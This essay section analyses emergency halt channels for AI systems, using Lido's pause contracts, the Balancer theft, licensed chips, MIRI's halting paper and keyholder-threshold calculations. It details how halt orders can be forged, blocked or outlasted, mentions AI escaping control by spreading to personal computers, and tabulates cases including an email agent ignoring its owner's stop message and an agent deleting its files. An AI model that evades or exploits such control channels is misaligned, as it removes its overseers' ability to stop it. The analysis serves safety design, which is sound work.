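Nobody has tested these limits in a real attack. By April 2026 Lido had used seals for three years without triggering one. Gathering three signatures should be far quicker than holding a vote, but may still be too slow to stop a theft that takes minutes.

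Lido's voters have shown little concern about a mistaken pause. The 2024 proposal *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* argued that such a pause would do limited harm because it would stop only withdrawals, and only temporarily. The proposal passed by 56.1 million LDO to 90 LDO. The final vote's main phase ended on 25 April, six days before the old seal expired, so a week's delay would have left Lido without a quick stop.

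Expiry dates are also easy to get wrong. One Lido page lists the main committee's right to pause as ending on 1 March 2026, while another lists the same seals as active until 12 September. The contract enforces whichever date its creators set, but a signer who relied on the wrong page might think a working seal had expired.

### A longer pause and a yearly sign of life

In April 2026, *CircuitBreaker*, a proposal on Lido's forum, recommended replacing the seals with one permanent contract, which Lido has since deployed on Ethereum. A committee can still pause each contract only once before LDO holders have to restore the committee's authority, but nobody has to replace the whole mechanism every year.

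The standard pause is now 21 days. The proposal allows ten days for two votes, four for the compulsory delay, and seven to investigate the problem and prepare a vote. The previous 11-day pause became too short when Lido added the delay, because a genuine emergency pause could end before voters had extended it. An attacker could have outlasted the pause by slowing down the vote, without blocking the halt order. The longer pause prevents this but nearly doubles the harm an impostor can do with one forged halt.

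Each committee must also send a *heartbeat*, a signed message that proves it can still act. The documentation for Lido's *CircuitBreaker* contract allows a year between heartbeats. A committee that misses the deadline loses the right to pause and cannot restore it on its own. This stops an abandoned committee from holding power indefinitely, and it can reveal lost keys before an emergency.

With a one-year heartbeat interval, a committee that loses its keys the day after a heartbeat may appear ready for another 364 days. Lido could shorten the interval to as little as 30 days, which would expose the problem sooner but give a working committee more chances to miss a deadline by accident. If an emergency came after a committee expired and before LDO holders appointed another, Lido would miss the halt.

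Some participants in Lido's forum want to remove the committee and let anyone trigger a pause by proving that a contract has broken one of its own rules, for example by paying out more than it received. The sender's identity would not matter, so there would be no keys to steal. But the discussion of *CircuitBreaker* points out that some failures break no rule, because outside events can cause a loss while the code runs as written. An AI company could use this approach for breaches that a log can prove, such as an agent using a forbidden password, but it would miss dangerous behaviour that no rule covered.

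### The Balancer theft of November 2025

Lido limited how long each pause could last, while Balancer, an exchange where customers trade against shared pools of tokens, put a time limit on the right to order a pause at all.

According to Balancer's *Emergency Pause*, during the first three months after the exchange's second version launched, a small group could halt trading if somebody found a serious flaw. Customers could still withdraw their money during a pause. After the three months, nobody could pause the exchange, including its own developers. Many individual pools had a similar window of six months.

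This rule gives strong protection against forged halts. Once the window closes, a thief who steals every key cannot stop trading, and neither a court nor a criminal can force the developers to stop it. But the rule relies on serious flaws coming to light within a few months.

In 2023 attackers robbed some of Balancer's older pools. The 2024 proposal *Payload PR* said Balancer could have prevented all the losses if it had been able to pause every affected pool. It proposed version 6 of one common pool type, with a four-year window for pausing. Balancer would also stop people from creating more pools of the previous version, but existing pools kept their expired pause windows.

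On 3 November 2025, attackers stole funds from pools of that type. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) quoted a security firm's estimate of about $128 million in losses. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security company OpenZeppelin, put the total at more than $120 million. OpenZeppelin had examined earlier versions of the code, before Balancer's developers added the part that the attackers exploited.

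FXStreet (2025) reported that Balancer could not pause the hack because it affected very old pools, but the Balancer statement it quoted said that "many were outside the pause window" and that the exchange had paused every pool it could. Rekt's *Balancer*, an account on a site that covers crypto thefts, supports the statement. It says that automatic controls run by the monitoring firm Hypernative triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that all the version 6 pools Balancer could pause were frozen a minute later. Version 5 pools stayed open because their pause windows had expired.

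The 2024 proposal is better evidence than any of these reports because Balancer's community wrote it before the theft, when there was no loss to excuse. It states that the older pools' six-month window had ended and that nobody could pause them.

It is less clear how much money the expired windows cost, because none of these accounts separates losses in pools that Balancer could pause from losses in pools that it could not. A pause 20 minutes after the first alert may also be too late for some pools, even where it works.

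With no pause available, rescuers had to remove the money themselves. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, listed about $8 million in recovered funds. Independent hackers saved $3.9 million of this, and Balancer and the security firm Certora withdrew the other $4.1 million from vulnerable older pools that attackers had not yet robbed. The block numbers listed for those pools on Ethereum suggest that the money stayed exposed for about nine days after the first theft before it was rescued. StakeWise, another crypto service, separately recovered about $19.7 million.

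### The cost of keeping the pause available

A longer window would have let Balancer stop trading in the older pools, but it would also have given an impostor more time to misuse the pause. *Payload PR* warned that someone could coerce Balancer's governors into pausing the pools and then removing everyone else's right to restart them. Customers could still withdraw, but the exchange could stop working for a long time. In Lido's design, an impostor with only three keys cannot extend a forged pause beyond its fixed term.

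Balancer accepted the risk in the next version of its exchange. Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)* lists a four-year window for pausing the central contract, followed by six months in which an existing pause can continue. Individual pools can have windows that last until 2106, the limit of the contract's date format.

In January 2026 Hypernative proposed going further by letting its software pause the new pools automatically. The software would look for signs of an attack and monitor the outside price feeds that some pools use. If a price moved too far, it would pause every pool that relied on that feed. This would save the minutes that signers need to assemble, but anyone who could distort a price feed might trigger a false halt in many pools without stealing a key. Hypernative sells this service, so it had an interest in stressing how well its pause had worked in November.

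An AI company could combine Lido's time limit with Balancer's longer-lasting right to pause. Duty staff could obey an unconfirmed order for, say, two hours, while a confirmed order would stay in force until somebody lifted it. If the order was forged, customers would lose only two hours of service, even if nobody at the company could prove the forgery.

If an attacker keeps the staff from confirming a genuine stop order, the dangerous system restarts by itself when the two hours end. An exchange can justify an automatic restart because customers need access to their money. But a company that has stopped a model for attacking other computers should keep it stopped when the period ends and bring in more senior staff.

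### Chips that run on a licence

A licence can make an AI system halt unless someone renews its permission to run. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with valid authorisation. CNAS called this an "operating license", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An AI system would lose its computing power if the chips it depended on had no licence.

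A simple version could use digital signatures and have four stages:

- *Issue.* A licensing authority, such as a government office, writes a short statement containing the chip's serial number and an expiry date, and signs it with a secret key.
- *Check.* The chip holds the matching public key. It verifies the signature and confirms that the serial number is its own, so nobody can use one chip's licence on another.
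- *Expiry.* When the date passes, the chip stops running AI work.
- *Renewal.* Before that happens, the authority normally sends a new licence with a later date. To halt the chip, it simply doesn't send one.

Replaying an expired licence achieves nothing if the chip has a clock that its owner cannot change. If the owner can set the date back, the licence will look valid again. A designer could avoid the clock by licensing a number of operating hours, but a chip used only half the time would then take twice as long to stop.

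An attacker has no halt order to forge or block. They would have to forge a licence instead, which would keep a chip running when it should stop.

### Seven days or thirty

The length of the licence determines how quickly the authority can halt a chip. Suppose chips receive a new licence every day at noon, and the last one arrives on 1 June. At 6 p.m. that day, the authority either decides to halt the chips or loses contact with them. The table shows what happens to chips with 7-day and 30-day licences.

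| Event from 6 p.m. on 1 June | 7-day licence | 30-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| The authority refuses all further renewals | Chips stop at noon on 8 June, after 6 days 18 hours | Chips stop at noon on 1 July, after 29 days 18 hours |
| No renewals get through for 10 days | Chips are off for 3 days 6 hours | Chips keep running |
| No renewals get through for 40 days | Chips are off for 33 days 6 hours | Chips are off for 10 days 6 hours |

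A chip keeps running for the time left on its licence, so a longer licence lets it survive a longer outage at the licensing office but also delays a halt. The choice of length depends on whether it is more dangerous for a system that should have stopped to run for three extra weeks or for a fault at the licensing office to cause a stoppage.

Neither licence is fast enough for an emergency. Anthropic's users lost access to Fable 5 less than five hours after the government's letter arrived in June 2026, while the 7-day licence takes about 35 times as long to expire. A one-hour licence would be fast enough, but any interruption of more than an hour would stop every chip.

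Licences make more sense as a backup. The authority could send a signed halt order and stop renewing licences at the same moment. If the order gets through, the chips stop at once. If an attacker blocks it, chips on a 7-day licence run for at most another week instead of indefinitely.

### Halting chips by blocking renewals

An attacker who wants a false halt can try to keep renewals from arriving by flooding the authority's servers with traffic, cutting a data centre's connection or destroying the signing key. As with any stop triggered by missing messages, the chip cannot distinguish an attack from a fault or a deliberate refusal to renew.

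Frequent renewal gives the operators time to respond when a renewal fails. If the chips renewed a 7-day licence every day, the operators would notice the first missed renewal about six days before the chips stopped. A licence is a few lines of signed text, so staff could carry a new one to the data centre on a memory stick. If the chips asked for a new licence only on the last day, an attacker could stop them by blocking renewal for one day.

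Blocking a central authority could do far more damage than blocking one data centre. If every advanced chip in a country needs licences from the same office, a long enough attack on that office stops them all, including those running hospital software or defending networks. Letting any of several offices issue licences would make this attack harder, but then one corrupt or compromised office could keep a dangerous system running after the others had refused.

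If an attacker instead used false evidence to persuade the authority to refuse renewals, the slow expiry would give the company days to challenge the refusal before its chips stopped.

### Nvidia's objection and the case for licensing

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, objected in 2025 that a kill switch in hardware would invite attackers. The objection is strongest against chips that obey a remote stop command, because anyone who stole the key for that command could stop every chip that accepted it. A flaw in the circuitry is also hard to repair once a manufacturer has sold millions of chips. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that another government can turn off.

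Supporters of licensing can answer part of the objection by pointing out that a licensed chip needs no stop command for a thief to misuse. A thief with the licensing key could keep chips running but could not turn them off. The licensing office would still become a target, and a fault in the circuit that checks licenses could let attackers stop a chip by other means. Replacing a stolen key would also require a secure way to update every chip, which attackers could target too.

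According to Axios, CNAS acknowledged that although versions of the technology already exist, they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. It also said that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips had the mechanism. Otherwise, a developer could avoid licensing by buying chips without it.

As introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. This could help officials find smuggled chips without giving officials or an attacker a way to turn the chips off.

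Companies can apply the same principle to an AI agent without new chips. An agent needs passwords or digital keys to reach email, files and payment systems. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking these credentials. If the credentials also expired every hour, an agent would lose access even if an attacker kept the operator's order from arriving. A short limit is more practical here than for chips, because losing one agent for an afternoon usually does less harm than losing a data centre. But anyone who could block a whole company's account could stop all its agents at once, so that order needs stricter checks than a block on a single request.

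### What MIRI asks for

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, are less optimistic about how ready the chip technology is. Their July 2025 paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rates the tools governments might use to halt AI development. Its lowest rating means that a technology has no working prototypes or that important parts of it remain undefined. The paper gives this rating to using chip features to monitor or restrict AI work, and to tracking chips through their own hardware, including with a later family of designs called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees.

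This is compatible with CNAS's view that versions of the technology exist. A chip may already be able to check a signature, but a licensing system also has to resist tampering by an owner who has months to work on the chip in a laboratory.

The paper gives its highest rating to several simpler measures, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting chips at the level of the whole data centre. A government that knew where large data centres were and whom to contact could therefore prepare to halt them without waiting for licensed chips.

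An appendix sets out what governments would need in an emergency, such as an AI system operating outside human control or a criminal using one for a large cyberattack. They would have to find the computers running the system and keep it from spreading, for example by making cloud companies check that their customers are real people. The researchers also want stock markets, power grids and other systems to have their own safeguards so that a failure caused by AI does not spread through them.

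The researchers are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that has already spread to personal computers. They suggest studying last resorts such as switching off parts of the power grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, or using cyber weapons. Licensed chips would not help much then, because the system could be running on ordinary computers that need no licence.

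The appendix does not discuss how recipients would check such an order. A forged order to black out a city could cut power to homes, hospitals and water pumps. Unlike a mistaken pause at Lido, the blackout would be harmful even if it ended after a fixed time. Before an emergency, grid operators would need to agree on how to authenticate these orders and practise doing so without cutting the power.

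## Comparing the cases: who may stop, who may restart and how many must agree

The table compares the main cases. Some involve alerts or requests for data, which a forger can fake in much the same way as a halt order.

| Case | Who could send the order | What the receiver checked | Time to take effect | How it ended | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord agent, 2026 | Anybody who copied the owner's display name | The name, but not the account number | Within the conversation | The agent had already deleted its files | Forged halt order obeyed |
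| Yue's email agent, 2026 | The owner, by phone message | Only the agent's own reading of the message | Never | Yue ended the program at the computer | Missed halt |
| American broadcast alerts, 2013 | Anybody who could log in to a station's alert unit | A password, apparently often the factory one | As soon as the unit aired the alert | Station staff disabled the unit | Forged alert |
| Dallas sirens, 2017 | Anybody who could produce the right radio signal | No encryption; other checks not public | Apparently at once | Engineers shut down the radio system; sirens silent after 95 minutes | Forged alert, then no working sirens |
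| Hawaii missile alert, 2018 | One officer on duty | A login and a click on "yes" | Seconds | A correction after 38 minutes | Mistaken alert |
| Polish trains, 2023 | Anybody with a suitable transmitter | Nothing | At once | Staff let the trains move again | False halts |
| Fake police requests, 2021 | Anybody in control of a police email account | The account, in Discord's case | Not public | The companies could not get the data back | Forged requests |
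| Anthropic's models, 2026 | The US Commerce Department | Two phone calls; other checks not public | About 4 h 40 min | Access returned after 19 days | Genuine order, but a broader halt than it required |
| Stop requests planted in files (ShutdownMod) | Anybody who could add text to a file | Nothing | The agent's next reply | Not tested | False halts in 0 to 26 of 32 tests, depending on the model |
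| Driverless taxis, 2023 | Anybody with a traffic cone | Nothing | At once | A technician reset the car | False halts |
| Simulated household robot | Anybody the robot could hear | At most, a written label for the speaker | The robot's next action | Not tested | False halts |
| Lido's GateSeal | Any three of six committee members | Three digital signatures | Once the third member signs | Would expire after 11 days | None; nobody had triggered it by April 2026 |
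| Balancer, 2025 | Authorised accounts, until each pool's pause window closed | Their keys | About 21 minutes after the first alert, in newer pools | Rescuers withdrew some of the remaining money | No halt possible in older pools |

Apart from Lido's seal, almost every order in these cases took effect without a second person having to agree. The cases are not a random sample, so counting the rows cannot show whether false or missed halts are more common.

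### How many keyholders should have to agree

To see the benefits and drawbacks of threshold approval, suppose an AI company has five keyholders. In an emergency, the company has a 0.8 probability of reaching any given keyholder in time. In any one attack, an impostor has a 0.02 probability of successfully posing as any given keyholder. Assume for now that these chances are independent, so one keyholder's absence doesn't make another's more likely.

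Under a 2-of-5 rule, a genuine halt fails only if the company reaches nobody or only one person. The chance of that is 0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or 0.67 per cent. An impostor succeeds by posing as at least two people, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or 0.38 per cent. The table gives the results for three rules if the company faces 20 attacks a year and one real emergency every five years.

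| Rule | Genuine halts that succeed | Forgeries that succeed | One false halt every | One missed halt every | Share of halts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 99.97% | 9.6% | 6 months | 15,600 years | 91% |
| 2-of-5 | 99.3% | 0.38% | 13 years | 740 years | 28% |
| 3-of-5 | 94.2% | 0.008% | 640 years | 86 years | 1% |

More than a quarter of halts are false even under 2-of-5, because attacks are a hundred times as common as emergencies.

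The best rule depends on how much harm a missed halt does compared with a false one. Moving from 1-of-5 to 2-of-5 prevents 1.845 false halts a year and adds 0.00128 missed ones. That is about 1,440 false halts prevented for each missed halt added, so the second approval is worthwhile unless a missed halt does more than about 1,440 times as much harm as a false one. Requiring a third approval prevents another 0.0753 false halts a year but adds 0.01024 missed ones, which is worthwhile only if a missed halt does less than about 7 times as much harm. If the ratio of harms is between about 7 and 1,440, 2-of-5 is best.

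If a false halt costs $1 million, for example, the company should choose 2-of-5 when a missed halt would cost between about $7 million and $1.44 billion. For a system that could cause a disaster, the cost of a missed halt may well exceed the upper limit. The company should then let one person stop the system and look for other ways to make false halts less costly.

These limits depend heavily on the assumptions, none of which is a measurement. Raising the threshold from *k* to *k* + 1 matters only when exactly *k* keyholders approve, or an impostor poses as exactly *k*. The ratio at which the two rules are equally good is therefore

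(*A* / *E*) × (*q* / *p*)ᵏ × ((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))⁵⁻ᵏ

where *A* is the number of attacks a year, *E* the number of emergencies a year, *p* the chance of reaching a keyholder and *q* the chance of impersonating one. With 2 attacks a year instead of 20, 2-of-5 is best for ratios from 0.7 to 144. If the emergency comes at night and *p* falls to 0.6, the range is 1.6 to 120, and the company fails to halt the system in about 9 per cent of emergencies.

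Appointing more keyholders makes it easier to reach enough of them. With the original probabilities, a 2-of-7 rule misses 0.04 per cent of genuine halts, but it lets through 0.79 per cent of forgeries, about twice as many as 2-of-5.

### One email system behind five keyholders

So far, the impostor has had to fool each person separately. But if all five keyholders approve orders through the same email system, an intruder who controls that system can approve an order in all their names.

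Suppose one attack in a hundred achieves this. The 3-of-5 rule would then allow a forgery about every five years instead of every 640, and false halts would rise from 1 to 52 per cent of all halts. Requiring all five keyholders to agree would still allow a forgery every five years.

A shared email system also makes a higher threshold less worthwhile. Moving from 2-of-5 to 3-of-5 prevents 98 per cent of the remaining forgeries when keyholders are independent, but only 27 per cent with the shared email system, and the company still misses almost nine times as many genuine halts.

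The same system can also block approvals. If it is down in 5 per cent of emergencies, the 2-of-5 rule misses 5.6 per cent of genuine halts instead of 0.67 per cent. Someone who wants a dangerous system to keep running has good reason to cause that outage.

Keeping each signing key on its keyholder's own device solves much of the problem, because an intruder in the email system can then delay or delete approvals but cannot create them. A flaw common to all the devices could still expose every key. Separate devices also don't help if the same forged evidence leads all five keyholders to approve the halt in good faith.

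### How chemical plants combine sensors

Chemical plants face the same tradeoff with the sensors that trigger an automatic shutdown. One faulty sensor can stop a safe plant or fail to stop a dangerous one, so engineers choose how many sensors must agree.

Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) provides the figures for four arrangements in the second and third columns below, assuming that every sensor fails independently. The last two columns use formulas from Ye's *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020) to show what happens if 15 per cent of faults affect all the sensors at once. The calculation assumes that a repair takes 72 hours, a value that reproduces Kenexis' rates of false stops.

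| Sensors that must agree | Fails to act when needed | False stops (one sensor = 1) | Fails to act, with shared faults | False stops, with shared faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 3.3% | 1 | 3.3% | 1 |
| 1-of-2 | 0.14% | 2 | 0.60% | 2 |
| 2-of-2 | 6.6% | 0.0006 | 6.6% | 0.15 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.43% | 0.002 | 0.81% | 0.15 |

With two sensors, engineers can reduce missed shutdowns only by allowing more false ones, or the reverse. A third sensor lets them reduce both. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the general rule that a *k*-of-*n* system, which acts when *k* of its *n* sensors agree, can tolerate *n* − *k* sensors that fail to act and *k* − 1 that act without cause. By the same rule, a 2-of-5 system of keyholders still works with three absent and withstands one impostor.

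Shared faults greatly reduce the benefit. With independent sensors, 2-of-3 voting cuts false stops by a factor of about 500, but if 15 per cent of faults are shared, the factor is less than 7. Fifteen per cent is realistic for failures to act. Lundteigen (2016) presented field data suggesting that 11 to 20 per cent of hidden dangerous faults in valves, detectors and similar equipment have a shared cause, at least twice the share in a 2013 handbook. The share may be different for false stops. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a stuck valve, which can prevent a needed stop but does not cause a false one.

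Ye also explains how false stops can lead to missed stops. Operators who lose trust in a safety system may bypass it, and every unnecessary restart gives them another chance to make a mistake. The industry's safety standard therefore requires plants to specify a maximum rate of false stops for each safety function, although Ye says engineers often overlook this. An AI company could set a similar limit for its halt channel and investigate whenever the rate of false stops exceeds it.

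A second sensor can confirm a reading almost immediately, but a second keyholder may take minutes to answer the phone. Sensor faults are also accidental, while an attacker looks for a weakness that the keyholders share, so a company should expect shared weaknesses to cause a larger proportion of its false halts than they do in a chemical plant.

### A short pause on one person's word

A company can reduce the harm from false halts by making them short. Suppose a missed halt does 100 times as much harm as a false halt lasting a day. On the original assumptions, 2-of-5 is the better rule at that ratio. But a false halt of 30 minutes does about a forty-eighth as much harm as a day-long one, which raises the ratio to 4,800 and makes 1-of-5 the better rule. So any keyholder should be able to pause the system for half an hour, and a second should have to agree before it stays off for longer. Forged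 pauses would then interrupt service for about 58 minutes a year.

This would have limited the damage to the Discord agent, provided it could only pause and not delete files. It might also have helped Balancer, whose governors feared that someone would misuse a lasting power to halt trading. They could have kept a short pause available for years with much less risk. It would not have helped in Hawaii, because an alert cannot be reversed once people have read it.

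An attacker could keep the system stopped by starting another pause whenever the last one ends. To limit this, an AI company could borrow the single-use rule from Lido's *CircuitBreaker* and give each keyholder one pause, which two others must restore after use. A thief with one key could then stop the system for 30 minutes, and a thief with all five could stop it for at most two and a half hours with single-person pauses.

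With that limit, a thief could use up the pauses and then start the real attack when no keyholder can act alone. Two keyholders must therefore always be able to order a full halt, no matter how many pauses have been used. Even one half-hour pause is enough for an attacker who wants to switch off security software during a break-in, so the company needs a backup for any AI system that protects others.

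### Stricter rules for restarting

At Lido, four of six committee members must sign before a new deposit can go ahead, but any one of them can halt deposits, according to its *Deposit Security Module*. In explaining the software that members run, Lido says the purpose is to protect customers even if most of the committee conspires against them. Someone who stole one key could therefore halt deposits but not approve a fraudulent one.

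Aviation regulators also require more evidence to restart than to stop. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in March 2019 on preliminary evidence. Planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The agency lifted the order in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections that each plane needed before flying again. Perez points out that the grounding order had no end date and that the planes' return did not depend on completing the accident investigation.

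Proof of repair is a better condition for restarting a dangerous AI system than an expiry date, because the danger may outlast the halt. Perez proposes that government halt orders state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them. The orders would also lapse after a short period unless the government renewed them on fresh evidence. The expiry would protect a company from an indefinite, unjustified halt, but anyone who prevented the renewal could get a dangerous system back online. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets neither a time limit for orders nor conditions for restarting.

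Strict restart rules can make a forged halt more harmful. If three of five keyholders must approve a restart, the company will fail to reach enough of them on the first attempt about once in 17 times. Approval can take much longer when several agencies must agree, as in Anthropic's case, where it took 19 days. A company should therefore have a quick restart procedure for halts that turn out to be forged and a slower one for halts that responded to a real danger.

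An attacker can exploit the quick procedure by falsely claiming that a genuine halt was forged. If one keyholder could withdraw an order, 9.6 per cent of attempts to forge a withdrawal would succeed on the earlier assumptions. Requiring three keyholders to agree reduces this to 0.008 per cent, but the attacker may find it easier to deceive three real keyholders than to impersonate them. Keyholders should sign a withdrawal only if the supposed sender, when called back, denies giving the order, and if monitoring that the AI system cannot alter shows no danger. Someone who controls both the sender's phone and the monitoring could still get the system restarted.

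A halted system also needs watching. In 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, which had been maintaining the air pressure in the brakes. The air leaked out, the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and 47 people died. An AI agent can similarly leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions that other systems will carry out after it stops. Staff have to find and cancel these, and keep checking that nothing has restarted.

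### Calling back during the pause

Staff who pause a dangerous system before calling the sender lose only some service during the call, whereas calling first leaves the system running. On the earlier assumptions, ten-minute call-backs would limit the service lost to forged pauses to about 19 minutes a year, without delaying a genuine halt.

A call-back needs a known sender to call, so it could have helped in Hawaii and with the fake police requests, but not on Poland's railways.

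The sender of a genuine order also needs a prompt answer. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage on the London Underground and passengers pulled the alarm. According to Perez, they saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A keyholder who hears nothing after ordering a halt may also try something riskier, such as cutting power to a whole building. The control software should acknowledge the order at once, even before staff confirm it.

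A forger who has taken over a keyholder's phone can answer the call-back and confirm the forged order. Staff can make that harder by also calling a second number or sending a colleague to the keyholder's office. A forger can also block every call, so that staff can neither confirm the order nor rule it out. The company needs a rule for that case, and the rule should depend on which system is off, not on the reason given in the order, because forgers would always claim the most serious danger.

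### A second independent route

Suppose a route for halt orders fails to deliver 5 per cent of genuine ones, and an intruder can send a forged order over it in 1 per cent of attacks. The company adds a second, independent route with the same weaknesses. If the system obeys an order from either route, it misses 0.25 per cent of genuine orders but accepts forgeries in 1.99 per cent of attacks. If it requires the order from both routes, it accepts forgeries in 0.01 per cent of attacks but misses 9.75 per cent of genuine orders. Sensor systems involve the same choice between 1-of-2 and 2-of-2 voting.

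Digital signatures avoid most of this tradeoff. If the company sends the same signed order over both routes, it misses fewer halts without allowing more forgeries, because an intruder on either route still needs a key to forge an order.

A second route would have helped Yue and the Texas cities whose sirens stopped working after an attack. But it has to be as secure as the first, because the attackers who hijacked radio stations in 2025 appear to have got in through backup routes.

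The two routes often share a component, such as a cable or the control software. An intruder who controls that component can discard both copies of a genuine order. As a last resort, a technician can disconnect one site's computers by hand, after calling the duty staff back to check that the instruction is genuine.

Disconnecting one site may also not be enough. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an AI agent, including the model, the program that runs it and its access to other services. Stopping the model does not cancel instructions it has already issued, and another company may control the computer that carries them out.

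### A worked AI halt channel

A hypothetical company runs a public chatbot, AI agents and model training in three data centres. Its five keyholders have signing keys on separate devices, and two duty officers are at work at all hours. Any employee can report a danger. California divides authority similarly at oil refineries, where any employee may recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit may order one.

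The times below are targets chosen for this example, in minutes after the first report.

| Time | What happens | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An employee or monitoring software reports a danger. The duty officers alert all five keyholders. | A keyholder who sees the danger can act without an alert. |
| 3 | One keyholder signs a 30-minute pause and sends it by two routes. The signature covers the time, the order's number and the systems to stop. | Another keyholder signs. |
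| 4 | Control software at each site verifies the order, acknowledges it and stops new work. | A duty officer phones the site, and a technician calls back and then disconnects the computers. |
| 6 | A person or simpler program has taken over any task that is dangerous to interrupt. | The software stops the task anyway. |
| 7 | The software checks that the system has stopped. Duty officers block the agents' passwords and cancel queued actions. | Duty officers treat any site that has not confirmed as still running. |
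| 7 to 17 | One duty officer calls the sender back while the other contacts more keyholders. | They try a second number or send somebody in person. |
| 17, danger confirmed | A second keyholder signs a full halt with no expiry date. | The pause continues while duty officers look for another keyholder. |
| 17, forgery confirmed | Three keyholders sign a withdrawal that names the order, and the sites restart. | The pause ends at minute 34, except for agents and training. |
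| 34, still uncertain | The chatbot returns without access to tools. Agents and training stay off until staff reach enough keyholders. | Senior staff take over the search. |

If two keyholders already agree at minute 3, they can order the full halt immediately. The duty officers still call both of them back, so a thief with two keys cannot count on the forgery going unnoticed. Restarting after a full halt takes three signatures, plus proof of a repair if the danger was real.

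A government letter ordering a shutdown is treated as a report of danger, not as a keyholder's signature. The duty officers call the department back to verify it, and in the meantime a keyholder decides whether to pause the service. A forged letter therefore cannot stop the service by itself.

The check at minute 7 follows Lido's example. After pausing a contract, *CircuitBreaker* checks that the contract has stopped and cancels the whole operation if it hasn't. But *CircuitBreaker* does not check in advance whether it has permission to pause a contract, and a later upgrade can remove that permission. The AI company could find such faults by having each keyholder halt a spare copy of the system every month. This would also reveal a lost key within about a month, compared with up to a year under Lido's current heartbeat interval.

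Under the earlier assumptions, at least one keyholder can start the pause in 99.97 per cent of emergencies, and two can order a full halt in 99.3 per cent. The plan must also list the services that need to continue by other means, as Sienicki and Sienicki recommend.

The rule for minute 34 is the least protected part. A thief who has one key and also blocks the company's calls can keep agents and training off for more than half an hour. The company accepts this because restarting a dangerous agent could do more harm than a longer outage. If its customers depended heavily on the agents, the company might instead restart the agents with permission only to read files.

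Staffing may be the largest cost. Keeping two officers on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which requires more than eight full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. A small company could hire an outside firm to provide this cover, but a forger could then impersonate that firm as well.
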